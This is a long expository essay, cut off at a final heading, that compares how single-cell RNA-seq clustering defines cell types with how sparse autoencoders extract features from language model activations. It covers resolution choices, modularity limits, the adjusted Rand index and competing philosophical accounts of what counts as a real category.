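# Method-dependent cell types in single-cell genomics and the discovery of features in neural networks

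## How cells are sorted into clusters and activations into features

Single-cell RNA sequencing (scRNA-seq) counts the RNA copies of each gene in many individual cells. Biologists use software to group cells with similar gene counts into clusters, which they interpret as cell types, such as neurons or T cells. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each SAE unit, together with its direction, is called a latent. Researchers interpret latents as features, the concepts or variables the larger network uses in its computation.

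In both fields, an algorithm returns categories that nobody labelled beforehand, and researchers then have to decide which of them are real. The output alone can't settle this, because a clustering program will divide almost any table of cells and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) will fit almost any set of activations. The number of categories and the boundaries between them also depend on settings that a person chose. Biologists have spent about a decade working out which clusters to believe. How much of their experience applies to neural networks depends first on how similar the two procedures are.

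### From tissue to a table of numbers

A single-cell analysis starts with a count matrix. *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* (Luecken and Theis, 2019) describes how a laboratory produces one. Technicians break a tissue into loose cells and isolate each cell in a well or droplet, where chemicals open the cell and enzymes copy its RNA into DNA. Each copy carries a barcode, a short sequence that marks the well or droplet it came from. In many protocols it also carries a tag for the original molecule, so that repeated copies of one molecule count once. After sequencing, software tallies the molecules into a table with a row for each gene, often more than 20,000, and a column for each barcode. Some droplets catch two cells and many catch none, so a barcode doesn't always correspond to a single cell.

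The next step is quality control, in which the analyst discards barcodes that do not look like single intact cells, based on the total count, the number of genes detected and the share of counts from mitochondrial genes. RNA leaks out through a torn membrane but mitochondria are too large to escape, so a damaged cell tends to have a low total count and a high mitochondrial share. The analyst has to choose the thresholds for both. *Quality Control*, a chapter in the online manual of the open-source genomics software project Bioconductor, compares two rules on the same 192 cells. Thresholds that adapt to the spread of the data remove 6 cells, and fixed round-number thresholds remove 39. In a set of blood cells, the adaptive rule also removes a population of real platelets, so a category can disappear before clustering begins. Luecken and Theis advise using lenient thresholds and revisiting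 them if the clusters later make no sense, but they warn against adjusting a threshold to improve a statistical test.

Two identical cells can still give very different totals, because the chemistry captures a varying share of their RNA. Normalization rescales the counts so that cells become comparable. In the usual version the analyst divides each count c by a size factor s, which is the cell's total relative to the average cell, and takes a logarithm:

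x = log₂(c/s + 1)

The logarithm makes ratios matter more than absolute differences, so a gene that averages 50 copies in one group and 10 in another separates the groups better than a gene that averages 1,100 and 1,000. Adding 1 avoids the logarithm of zero and damps differences between small, noisy counts. Bioconductor's *Normalization* gives an example in which a doubling from 1 to 2 becomes a difference of 0.58 and a doubling from 10 to 20 becomes 0.93, where the logarithm alone would give 1 for both. Dividing by the total assumes that differences in total RNA are of no interest. Stimulated T cells make more RNA, for example, and this normalization removes that difference. An analyst who wants to keep it can scale by foreign RNA instead, if the laboratory added the same amount to every cell.

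The analyst then chooses which genes to use for clustering. (Genomics software often calls a gene a "feature", a usage unrelated to features in neural networks.) Most genes vary between cells only because of noise, and the amount of noise depends on how active the gene is. The program therefore fits a curve of variance against average activity and ranks genes by how far they lie above it. Bioconductor's *Feature selection* keeps 4,000 genes by default and describes any number from 1,000 to 5,000 as reasonable. Which variation counts as noise depends on the research question. Some studies focus on genes that track how strongly an immune cell is activated, but in a study meant only to identify cell types, those genes can cause cells to cluster by activation strength.

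Several thousand genes are still too many dimensions for distances between cells to be reliable. Principal components analysis replaces the genes with new axes, each a weighted combination of genes, ordered by how much of the variation among cells they capture. Practitioners keep only the first 10 to 50 axes, because biological processes tend to change the activity of many genes together and so appear in the early axes, while random noise affects each gene separately and ends up mostly in the later ones. Bioconductor's *Principal components analysis* describes the number kept as "reasonable" but arbitrary. The exact number probably matters less than the other choices, because the later axes explain little of the variance.

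### From neighbours to named clusters

Each cell is now a point in a space of a few dozen dimensions. The program finds each cell's nearest neighbours and builds a graph linking cells that share neighbours, with more weight on links between cells that share more. A community-detection algorithm, usually Louvain or Leiden, then looks for groups of cells that are more densely connected to each other than to the rest. The analyst sets a resolution, which controls whether the algorithm returns fewer, larger groups or more, smaller ones, but does not set the number of groups directly.

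On 4,147 blood cells, the default settings in Bioconductor's *Clustering* give 11 clusters of 36 to 1,007 cells each. Using more neighbours per cell gives 10 clusters, weighting the graph's edges differently gives 12, and lowering the resolution gives 6. The Leiden algorithm with a different objective gives 60, six of which contain a single cell. Because the graph keeps no information about distances beyond the neighbours, a crowded region of cells also tends to split into more clusters than a sparse one, even where the biology is no more varied.

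The clustering program numbers the clusters, and biologists identify them by their marker genes. For each cluster, the program compares every gene's activity with its activity in the other clusters and ranks the genes by the size of the difference. The top ten or twenty genes are usually enough for a biologist to recognise the cells. The ranking depends on the measure of difference. For one blood-cell cluster in Bioconductor's *Marker gene detection*, ranking by the difference in means relative to the spread puts the gene *FTL* second, although nearly every cell in every cluster shows some *FTL*. Ranking by the share of cells in which a gene appears drops *FTL* from the top ten and brings in *CD14*, the textbook marker of monocytes. The ranking also depends on which other cells are in the sample. If all of them are T cells, the genes that distinguish T cells from other cell types will not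 show up as markers.

Naming the clusters is the slowest step. According to Bioconductor's *Cell type annotation*, obtaining clusters is fairly easy, but saying what each one represents is harder, especially because biologists dispute what a cell type is. An expert can quickly name the major types from known markers, but *Filling in the map*, a guide to annotating single-cell data, notes that the expert has to repeat the work whenever the clustering or the quality thresholds change, or a new sample arrives. Automatic tools are faster but less accurate. *Cell type assignment* (2026), a set of training slides from the childhood-cancer charity Alex's Lemonade Stand, counts dozens of such methods and sorts them into two families. Some look up a cluster's active genes in a database of markers, and others compare the new cells with a reference set that someone has already labelled. Both depend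 on earlier human judgement. For example, the slides quote the compilers of one marker database, who went through thousands of published articles and used internet search engines to find phrases stating that a gene is expressed in some kind of cell.

Analysts do not always follow the steps in order. Bioconductor advises them not to worry about finding an "optimal" clustering, but to try naming the clusters and change the settings if the names do not answer their question. This is sensible for exploring data, but it means that the clusters in a finished study are the ones the analyst was satisfied with, and a plot of them does not show the earlier attempts.

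### Scoring the agreement between two groupings

Anyone who wants to know how much a choice matters needs a number for how far two groupings of the same cells agree. The usual one is the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It ignores the names of the groups and looks at pairs of cells. For every pair, one asks whether the two cells share a group in the first grouping and whether they share a group in the second. The index is then

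ARI = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

where "observed" is the number of pairs that sit together in both groupings, "expected" is the number that would do so by chance given the group sizes, and "maximum" is the average of the two groupings' own counts of together-pairs.

The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree, with a score of 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For example, suppose one analysis sorts six cells into {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, and another sorts them into {a, b} and {c, d, e, f}, so they disagree only about c. Of the 15 possible pairs of cells, the first analysis groups 6 together, the second groups 7 together, and both group the same 4 together (ab, de, df and ef). The number of shared pairs expected by chance is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, and the index uses the average of 6 and 7, which is 6.5, as the maximum. The score is therefore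 (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or about 0.32.

Suppose the second analysis had instead returned {a, b, c}, {d, e} and {f}. It would keep every boundary from the first analysis and add one, yet the index would be about 0.71, well short of 1. A middling score can therefore come from a real conflict or from finer splitting, and the index alone does not distinguish between them. This matters when interpreting results such as those in *The impact of package selection and versioning on single-cell RNA-seq analysis* (Rich, Moses and colleagues, 2024). The study ran the two most widely used analysis packages, Seurat and Scanpy, on the same blood cells with default settings. The resulting clusterings had an ARI of 0.53, although most users suppose that the two packages do much the same thing.

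### From activations to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, the activation vector h. Reading this vector entry by entry, one neuron at a time, works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They favour the explanation of superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular combination of neurons. This can work if only a few features are active at once. A useful decomposition should then have more directions than neurons, with few of them in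 use on any one token.

An SAE looks for such a decomposition in two steps. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they are

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row for each latent. Multiplying it by h and adding the offsets b_enc gives every latent a score, and the function σ sets most of the scores to zero. What remains is z, a long list with few non-zero entries, whose length is the dictionary size. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column for each latent, and that column is the latent's direction. The reconstruction ĥ adds up the directions, each in the amount given by z, plus a constant offset b_dec. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets, over a great many activations, to lower the loss

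L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α L_reg(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by α. In the original design, this penalty is the sum of the entries of z.

An example with two neurons and three latents shows the effect of the sparsity penalty. Suppose the activation vector h is (3, 4), the latents have unit-length directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and all offsets are zero. Three units of the first direction plus four of the second reconstruct h exactly, with a penalty of 7α. Five units of the third direction alone also reconstruct it exactly, with a penalty of 5α. Both reconstructions have zero error, so the penalty favors the single latent. Training also adjusts the directions, and a direction like the third is worth having only if many activations lie near it.

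The common variants differ mainly in how they keep z sparse. A ReLU SAE sets negative scores to zero and relies on a penalty in the loss to keep the positive scores few and small. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest scores for each activation and sets all others to zero, which fixes the sparsity in advance. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets any score below it to zero.

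The researcher chooses the model, the layer, the text, the SAE variant, the sparsity and the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a single layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 in detail. Some latents stopped responding to anything during training, and the team reset these to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. They looked for a simple measure of quality, comparable to test error elsewhere in machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. Even with every setting fixed, the random seed used for training affects which latents appear.

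A trained latent has no name either. To describe it, researchers collect the passages of text on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. With thousands of latents this is too much reading for people, so a language model usually reads the passages and writes a short description. Researchers then test the description by having a model use it to predict which new passages activate the latent. The share it gets right is the detection score. A good description is only limited evidence that the latent reflects something the network learned. Gerasimov and colleagues note from earlier work that SAEs can yield plausible descriptions even when the network has random weights.

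Bricken and colleagues also check whether a latent's effect on the model's later output fits its description. Their training loss doesn't use these effects, so the effects can serve as fairly independent evidence. Marker genes lack that independence because the analyst computes them from the same counts used to form the clusters.

| Step | Single-cell analysis | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
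| Raw data | Gene counts of one cell | Activation vector of one token |
| Selection | Tissue, quality thresholds, variable genes | Model, layer, text |
| Grouping method | Neighbour graph and community detection | Training on reconstruction and sparsity |
| Setting for fineness | Resolution | Dictionary size |
| Category | Cluster, read as a cell type | Latent, read as a feature |
| Evidence for a name | Marker genes | Passages that activate the latent |
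| Who names it | Expert or annotation tool | Researcher or language model |
| Labels per item | Usually one | Several |

The largest difference is in the last row. Clustering usually puts each cell in exactly one group, whereas the main SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained describe each token with up to 64 of 16,384 latents. The adjusted Rand index requires each item to belong to exactly one group, so it does not apply directly to SAEs. To compare two SAEs, researchers instead match latents by the angle between their directions. Gerasimov and colleagues accept a match when the cosine of that angle is at least 0.7, a threshold that the analyst also has to choose.

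## What a cell type is, and what a feature is

An adjusted Rand index or a cosine threshold measures whether two analyses return the same groups. To call either analysis wrong, a researcher also needs some idea of what the groups are meant to be. Biologists disagree about what a cell type is, and the word "feature" has almost as many meanings as "cell type".

### Cluster, type, state and name

Discussions of single-cell data often confuse four things: a cluster, a cell type, a cell state and a name. A cluster of basophils, which are white blood cells, is a set of particular cells from particular samples whose gene counts were similar in one analysis. The cell type is the kind of cell that bodies keep producing, whether or not anyone sequences it. A cell state is a temporary condition of such a cell, such as releasing the contents of its granules. The name "basophil" comes from the way the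 cell takes up basic dyes, as seen under a microscope. *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* gives the entry for "basophil" in a shared, computer-readable dictionary of cell names, which defines the cell by its lobed nucleus, granules and certain surface proteins. RNA counts measure none of these directly. An analyst who labels a cluster "basophil" is therefore using RNA counts to infer that its cells fit a definition based on cell structure and surface proteins.

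Letting the clusters define the types would avoid the inference, but the philosopher of biology Fridolin Gross (2023) objects to this in *Do Single-cell Experiments Challenge the Concept of Cell Type?* He compares the idea with pheneticism, an older school that sorted organisms by overall similarity and ignored ancestry. He argues that "overall similarity" has no fixed meaning, because the result depends on which properties one measures and how one weights them. A change in a few genes can alter what a cell does, while the stage of the division cycle can change a cell's gene activity a good deal without changing its type. Gross also points to two practices that would make no sense if clusters defined types. Biologists judge clustering methods by whether they recover cell types already accepted, and they usually want proof that a new cluster's cells work differently before they accept it as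 a type.

### Five accounts of cell type

Classifying cells by function and form goes back to the early microscopists. On this account, a fibroblast is a cell that helps form connective tissue by secreting collagen. In 2017, *Cell Systems* published a group of researchers' answers to the question *What Is Your Conceptual Definition of "Cell Type"?* According to *Towards a pragmatic definition of cell type* (Lubiana and Nakaya, 2021), many of them gave function the central role. But the group reached no consensus, and "function" is itself hard to define in biology.

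The lineage account sorts cells by their place in the tree of divisions that starts from the fertilised egg. This works well for blood but is less helpful in the brain, where one progenitor can produce several kinds of neuron and later produce cells that are not neurons. The neuroscientist Hongkui Zeng makes this point in her 2022 review *What is a cell type and how to define it?* and prefers to start from evolution. In her account, new cell types arose when an ancestral type duplicated and the copies diverged. Each type keeps its identity through a small set of transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off, and a new type requires a new set. The nematode worm *C. elegans* fits this account well. *Open Frontiers in Neural Cell Type Investigations* reports that each of the worm's mature neuron types has its own combination of one family of these proteins.

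A related account leaves out history and looks for a regulatory programme that is stable now. Genes regulate one another in a network, which returns to certain patterns of activity, called attractors, after a small disturbance. On this account, each cell type is one attractor. Gross connects the idea with the biologist Conrad Waddington's picture of a marble rolling down a landscape of valleys. In *What is a cell type?*, Fleck, Camp and Treutlein (2023) argue that cell atlases, which assign "types" from molecular features, should next chart perturbations in human model systems. The proposal has some merit here because a single snapshot of gene activity gives little information about stability.

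Lubiana and Nakaya treat the cell type as a working convention. For them, a class of cells counts as a cell type if it is explicitly defined, theoretically useful, and has members that researchers can identify in a stated group of organisms.

### Three hard cases

These accounts agree on many familiar cells. The table applies them to three awkward ones.

| Account | Half-mature oligodendrocyte | Activated T cell | Same function, different lineage |
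|---|---|---|---|
| Function and form | Not yet the mature type | New type if its work differs enough | One type |
| Developmental lineage | On the branch, with no clear point of entry | Same type as before | Two types |
| Evolutionary origin | Depends on which identity factors are active | Same type as before | One or two, depending on ancestry |
| Stable regulatory programme | No type until it settles | New type only if the change persists | One or two, depending on the programmes |
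| Working convention | Wherever the definition puts it | Both "T cell" and "activated T cell" | One or two, depending on the purpose |

Oligodendrocytes insulate nerve fibres. In sequencing data, they form one continuous trail from progenitor to mature cell, which Zeng interprets as many states of gradual maturing. Her rule of thumb, which she does not present as absolute, is that gene activity tends to change gradually when a cell changes state and abruptly when it changes type. Her own example does not fit the rule well, since she lists progenitors and oligodendrocytes as separate classes even though one changes gradually into the other. An earlier catalogue avoided the problem by including only cells that had finished differentiating. However, some accepted types have not finished differentiating, and even specialised cells can become less specialised. *Respiratory epithelial cell types,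 states and fates* reports that after an injury, club cells in the airways of mice can turn into basal cells, a less specialised type.

Whether an activated T cell is a separate type depends largely on how one separates type from state. Types are usually considered stable and heritable, while states are temporary responses to signals or circumstances. *Mind the Map*, a review of one family of immune cells, sets a numerical threshold for stability by defining cell types as cells that do not convert into another type in more than 95% of all conditions, physiological or not. T cells count as a type under this rule, so activation would not change their type. The 95% figure is less exact than it looks, because nobody has a complete list of conditions from which to calculate it.

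Clustering does not apply any such rule. *A who's who of cell types in skeletal muscle* notes that dividing cells, for example, share the activity of their division genes and can end up between types. Lubiana and Nakaya accept this and treat a state as another class, so a dividing fibroblast belongs to both the fibroblasts and the dividing cells. That makes annotation easier, but it gives up a single tree of types and does not answer which properties last.

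Microglia, the resident immune cells of the brain, are an example of the third case. They descend from progenitors in the embryonic yolk sac, while immune cells in the rest of the body have a different developmental origin. Classifying cells strictly by lineage separates microglia from macrophages elsewhere that do similar work, while classifying them broadly by function can group them together. Classifying by evolutionary ancestry may give another grouping, because sister types with a common evolutionary ancestor can arise in different developmental lineages. Striated muscle, by contrast, evolved independently in jellyfish and vertebrates, so muscle cells that look and work alike in the two groups do not come from one ancestral muscle type.

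### Why an algorithm can cut a continuum anywhere

Zeng and Sanes propose defining types by discontinuous variation, drawing boundaries only where there are gaps. This works for the upper branches of the tree, such as the split between neurons and immune cells, but lower down the gaps often disappear. Zeng describes a family of excitatory neurons in the mouse cortex whose gene activity shifts gradually from the upper layers to the deep ones. Cells at the two ends are clearly different, but there is no obvious place to divide the cells in between and no obvious number of types.

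Suppose a clustering program is given 100 cells spaced evenly along a line and links each cell to the five nearest on either side. A cut anywhere well away from the ends breaks 15 links, because it crosses one link between adjacent cells, two between cells two steps apart, and so on up to five. If there were a wide gap after the fiftieth cell, a cut there would break none. Without the gap, the links provide no reason to prefer one position, so the boundary depends on the algorithm's bias toward certain group sizes, its random start and accidents of sampling. Raising the resolution only adds more such cuts. Zeng observes that such clusters can in theory be subdivided endlessly, and that sequencing more cells produces more of them.

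The two ends still differ in this example, and only the boundary between them is an artefact. Zeng therefore recommends a hierarchy with firm upper levels and fuzzier lower ones rather than an exact count of types. *Cell types as species* describes another proposal, which treats types as fuzzy sets, so that each cell has a probability of belonging to each of several well-defined archetypes. This keeps the gradient and still gives biologists names to use.

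### Four meanings of "feature"

Cluster, type and name have rough counterparts in an SAE, but cell state does not. A cell can enter a state and later leave it, while an activation vector belongs to one token at one layer and does not change over time.

"Feature" often means a direction in activation space, a usage that comes from the linear representation hypothesis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) divides this hypothesis into two claims, that every representation in a language model lies along a one-dimensional line and that the model's internal activity is a sparse sum of such representations. "Feature" can also mean a variable in the network's computation, like a variable in a program. Some researchers use it for a human concept, such as "Wednesday" or "temperature", and others for whatever unit makes the network easiest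 to describe. Something can be a feature in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a network may compute with a quantity that people have no word for, and a researcher may be able to read a familiar concept from activations that the network never uses for the task at hand.

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a list of d numbers to some of the possible inputs. A function that maps each number token to its value is a feature with d = 1. Since anyone could bundle two unrelated features and call them one feature with d = 2, the definition needs a test for genuine multidimensionality. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts a and b that are either statistically independent,

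p(a, b) = p(a) p(b),

or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent in this sense. The breed of a dog is a case of parts that exclude each other. Points spread around a circle pass neither condition, because knowing the horizontal position narrows the vertical one to at most two values, and most points have both coordinates different from zero.

To look for irreducible features, they grouped the latents of existing SAEs by direction and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group's reconstructions, and the months and the years of the twentieth century did the same in others. Real data meet the definition only to a degree. When the team ranked 1,000 groups on the definition's two conditions, days came 9th, months 28th and years 15th, and a different way of combining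 the two scores moved months to 105th. They could not say whether the other high-scoring groups were features that nobody had managed to interpret.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, answered 31 of 49 correctly. The researchers moved the model's internal position on the circle to another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer would, which is good evidence for a variable in the computational sense. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, so finding a tidy shape in the activations does not establish that the model uses it for the obvious purpose.

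The circle can also look discrete or continuous, depending on the text the researchers feed in. Plain weekday tokens cluster at seven corners with nothing in between, but when the researchers used phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the points moved towards Sunday and Tuesday. Similarly, a gradual transition would look like a gap in a tissue sample with no half-mature cells.

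### One concept with several valid descriptions

If a concept occupies a circle, an SAE has to build it from straight directions, which it can do in more than one way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) works out the options for manifolds, which are smooth curved shapes of low dimension. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space containing the whole shape, and the same latents are active at every point. In tiling, each latent covers one patch of the shape.

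A circle of radius 1 makes the ambiguity concrete. Place three latents in its plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. For any point on the circle, let each latent be active by the amount

z = ⅔ (1 + cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the point and the latent's direction. The three contributions then add up exactly to the point, and the total activity is always 2. Now turn all three directions by 60 degrees. The new latents also reconstruct every point exactly, with the same total activity, so the training loss from the earlier section cannot distinguish the two solutions. Yet each new direction has a cosine of only 0.5 with the nearest old one, below the 0.7 that Gerasimov and colleagues require for a match. By that measure the two SAEs share no latents, although both describe the circle perfectly and span the same plane.

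Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found neither clean capture nor clean tiling. Reconstructing a shape took more latents than its dimension required, and the latents overlapped. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that respond to the last digit, and so activate every ten years, and others that encode the decade.

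How to group latents is another analytical choice. Engels and colleagues grouped them by the similarity of their directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on latents for colours, days and temperature. Direction similarity failed to separate the three concepts, but two measures based on which latents are active together separated them well. Although the comparison used only three latents per concept, direction similarity can fail more generally, because latents that cover different parts of a curve need not point in similar directions.

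### Realist and pragmatic readings

A realist about cell types holds that an organism contains certain kinds of cell and that a classification can be right or wrong about them. Xia and Yanai (2019), in *A periodic table of cell types*, offer a strong version, which Gross likens to sorting chemical elements and their isotopes. Most realists can accept a weaker version. *Cell types as species* reports an argument that no essence defines a cell type, because it would have to be shared by all members of the type and by no other cells. The alternative is a kind whose properties tend to occur together. On either version, a researcher who splits one type, merges two, or mistakes a state for a type has made an error, even if the resulting groups are convenient.

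For a pragmatist such as Lubiana or Nakaya, dividing a continuum into five cell types is acceptable if the definition specifies where the divisions fall, other researchers can identify the cells, and the types are useful to someone. "Cells bigger than 7.835 micrometres" is explicit but probably useless. The usefulness test is rather weak, though, because researchers pass it just by publishing the types they define. Lubiana and Nakaya say that 200 cell types in a fruit-fly study pass automatically, because the researchers who defined them found them useful.

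The choice of definition affects which groups of cells count as types. When an international project named more than 3,300 types of human brain cell, The New York Times (2023) reported that the researchers knew little about what the newly discovered cells do. Someone who defines types by function would have to treat many of these groups as only candidate types. An evolutionary realist could accept them sooner, if they reflect separate regulatory identities, and a pragmatist could accept them as soon as the catalogue is useful to someone.

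Engels and colleagues describe features in realist language. They want to find the "ground truth" variables of language models, though they concede that their definition is purely statistical and may not give the best account of what models use. If the variable is a circle, a realist would say that seven latents labelled with the seven weekdays split one variable into seven, even if each label is accurate. A pragmatist would see a mistake only if the labels failed to predict which new passages activate the latents, or if changing the latents didn't have the expected effects.

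Bhalla and colleagues are realists about the curves and closer to pragmatists about the latents. They show that moving an activation along a curve changes the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the curve matters to the computation. They argue that different training runs can give "different but equally valid decompositions" of the same curve. They consider it a mistake to interpret a latent alone, which can produce a meaning that isn't there, or to steer with one latent and push the activation off the curve. This could explain why latents are unstable, but perhaps too readily, since one could offer the same explanation for any two dictionaries that disagree. It is justified in a given case only if we can show that both dictionaries cover the same curve, which is one reason to compare the subspaces that groups of latents span as well as the latents themselves.

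## Resolution and the number of categories

Neither a continuum of cells nor a neural network's circular representation of the weekdays divides naturally into a particular number of parts, so the number of categories in an analysis depends at least partly on the method. In clustering, it depends mainly on the resolution. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), it depends on the dictionary size and, less obviously, on the sparsity.

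### How the resolution decides which groups merge

The Louvain algorithm looks for the grouping of cells with the highest modularity, and Leiden often does too. Modularity is a score that compares the edges inside each cluster with the number that chance would put there. With a resolution parameter γ, in the form that Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011) analyse in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, it is

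Q = Σ_c [L_c/m − γ (K_c/2m)²]

The sum runs over the clusters c. The graph has m edges, of which L_c have both ends in cluster c. K_c is the cluster's total degree, the sum of the edge counts of its cells, so an edge inside the cluster counts twice. In a weighted graph, weights replace counts. The first term is the share of all edges that lie inside the cluster. The squared term is the share expected if every cell kept its number of edges but the edges were connected at random. Setting γ to 1 gives the original score, and a higher γ penalizes large clusters more.

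From this one can work out when two clusters a and b will merge. Suppose e edges run between them. Merging turns those into inside edges, which raises the first term by e/m. It also replaces K_a² + K_b² with (K_a + K_b)², which is larger by 2K_aK_b, so the penalty grows by γK_aK_b/2m². The merger raises Q exactly when the gain exceeds the penalty, or

e > γ K_a K_b / 2m

In a graph with m = 10,000 edges, two groups with a total degree of 200 each would have 200 × 200 / 20,000 = 2 edges between them by chance. If there are actually three, the same two groups merge at γ = 1, where the threshold is 2, and stay separate at γ = 2, where it is 4.

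The rule depends on m, the size of the whole graph, so adding unrelated cells can change whether two groups merge. Suppose the analyst adds many cells from another tissue, which bring in 30,000 new edges but none that touch either group. The threshold at γ = 2 falls from 4 to 1, and the two groups merge. A resolution that worked in one dataset may therefore fail to separate the same groups in another.

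Fortunato and Barthélemy showed in *Resolution limit in community detection* that, at γ = 1, two groups joined by a single edge can merge if each has fewer than about √(m/2) edges inside it, however dense they are. Their example is a ring of 30 cliques, each with five nodes and every possible edge among them, with a single edge joining each clique to the next. Treating each clique as its own group gives a modularity of 0.876, but grouping neighbouring cliques in pairs gives 0.888. With 22 cliques or fewer, pairing would not raise the modularity.

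Raising γ above about 1.36 separates the cliques again, but this works because they are all the same size, and cell populations vary in size. Lancichinetti and Fortunato show that a γ high enough to separate small groups can also split a large group that has no internal structure. They take two cliques of 13 nodes and one random group whose nodes average 100 edges, and join the three by single edges. Once the random group has more than about 230 nodes, every value of γ either merges the cliques or splits the random group. The problem may well be worse in a graph of cells, because a large group of similar cells has edges only between near neighbours, so a cut through it breaks fewer edges than a cut through a random group.

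Bioconductor suggests a workaround: keep the main clustering and cluster one group again by itself, using newly chosen genes. This splits a cluster of 570 blood cells into five subclusters of 34 to 155 cells. The manual notes that when there are no distinct populations to separate, the program will divide the cells by more modest differences, so a second round will usually produce subclusters.

Even at a fixed γ, many groupings may score almost as high as the best one. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) calculate in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* that with k loosely connected groups of similar size, merging two of them lowers modularity by at most 2/k², or 0.005 for 20 groups. There are at least 2^(k−1) ways of combining neighbouring groups, or more than 500,000 for 20 groups, so an algorithm can easily stop at a high-scoring grouping that isn't the best.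 In three real metabolic networks, high-scoring groupings differed even in what the largest modules contained. High modularity is therefore poor evidence that a particular set of clusters is the right one.

### Six clusters or sixty

The 4,147 blood cells from the first section show how much these choices matter in practice.

| Method and settings | Clusters | Cells per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Louvain, default settings | 11 | 36 to 1,007 |
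| Louvain, 20 neighbours per cell | 10 | 36 to 1,013 |
| Louvain, Jaccard edge weights | 12 | 36 to 1,010 |
| Louvain, resolution 0.1 | 6 | 36 to 1,746 |
| Leiden, "cpm" objective | 60 | 1 to 190 |

Jaccard weights depend on the share of neighbours that two cells have in common. The last run changed the objective from modularity to the constant Potts model (CPM) as well as the algorithm from Louvain to Leiden, so the 60 clusters may not reflect a difference between the algorithms. Unlike modularity, CPM does not compare the graph with a random one. It merges two groups of n_a and n_b cells when the edges between them exceed γ n_a n_b, so γ is a minimum edge density and has a different scale than it does under modularity. The same γ can give a dozen clusters under modularity and dozens under CPM. Comparing the algorithms themselves would require running Leiden on modularity at the same γ.

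A cluster of 36 cells appears in all five runs. The published listings give only sizes, but these are very probably the same cells, and a biologist could reasonably trust that group more than the boundaries that change between runs. But Bioconductor also uses k-means, which places a chosen number of centres, k, and assigns each cell to the nearest one. With k = 10, a cluster of 36 appears with one way of choosing the starting centres but not with another.

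For k-means, the analyst can choose k with the gap statistic, which compares how tightly the cells sit around their centres in the real data and in simulated data. The analyst takes the k at which the real data are tighter by the widest margin. Here that k is 26, more than twice the Louvain default.

"Orchestrating Single-Cell Analysis with Bioconductor" does not treat this as a problem. It compares clustering to a microscope, zooming out to show the major cell types and in to show subtypes or states, and says the best setting depends on the scientific aim. It also reports, from experience, that tuning the settings to maximize a quality score tends to separate only the broad types, because such scores penalize any weakly separated cluster.

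The comparison is fair for an analyst who wants to divide T cells more or less finely. But raising γ will divide a continuum as readily as a mixture of distinct types, whereas a microscope does not add boundaries to a uniform field. Opticians also know the magnification beyond which a lens only enlarges the blur, but the modularity formula does not give a corresponding value of γ. In Lancichinetti and Fortunato's example, no single value of γ identifies both the small groups and the large one.

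### Estimating the number, or showing every level

Some programs estimate the number of cell types themselves. Fourteen of them were tested on 160 mixtures of mouse cells, with 5 to 20 labelled types and 200 cells of each. SHARP and densityCut tended to return too few types, and SC3, ACTIONet and Seurat too many. Monocle3 and scLCA were among the most accurate at estimating the number. The overestimates grew when there were more cells of each type, and making half the types rare generally lowered the estimates. SC3's clusters matched the labels comparatively well, although it found far too many of them. The labels came from a mouse cell atlas, so some of the surplus clusters may be real subtypes that the atlas did not distinguish.

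Zappia and Oshlack (2018), in *Clustering trees*, offer a way to delay choosing a resolution. Their program, clustree, draws clusterings of the same cells at a series of resolutions, with a row of nodes for each resolution and a node for each cluster. Lines connect each parent cluster to the clusters in the next row that contain its cells. For each line, the program calculates what share of the cells in the new cluster came from that parent. If a new cluster of 100 cells contains 95 from one parent, a group has divided. If it contains 55 from one parent and 45 from another, the boundary between the parents has moved.

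Zappia and Oshlack treat clusters with several parents as a warning sign of over-clustering. In simulated data with one group or none, new clusters kept forming from several old ones. They then clustered 2,700 blood cells at resolutions from 0 to 5. Four branches appeared at 0.1, and the B cells stayed in a separate branch as the resolution rose to 1. As it rose further towards 5, more and more clusters had several parents.

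The tree does not determine which resolution to use, as its developers note. A tutorial for the Seurat package uses a resolution of 0.6 on these cells and notes that 0.8 would separate memory from naive T cells, a distinction immunologists already accept. Someone who didn't know of that distinction would see one more split in the tree, with nothing to mark it as important. Analysts therefore tend to use the tree alongside other checks. *Molecular and spatial transcriptomic classification of midbrain dopamine neurons*, for instance, combines a tree over resolutions from 0.1 to 1.1 with a test of whether clusters persist when some cells are removed.

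### Feature splitting and absorption

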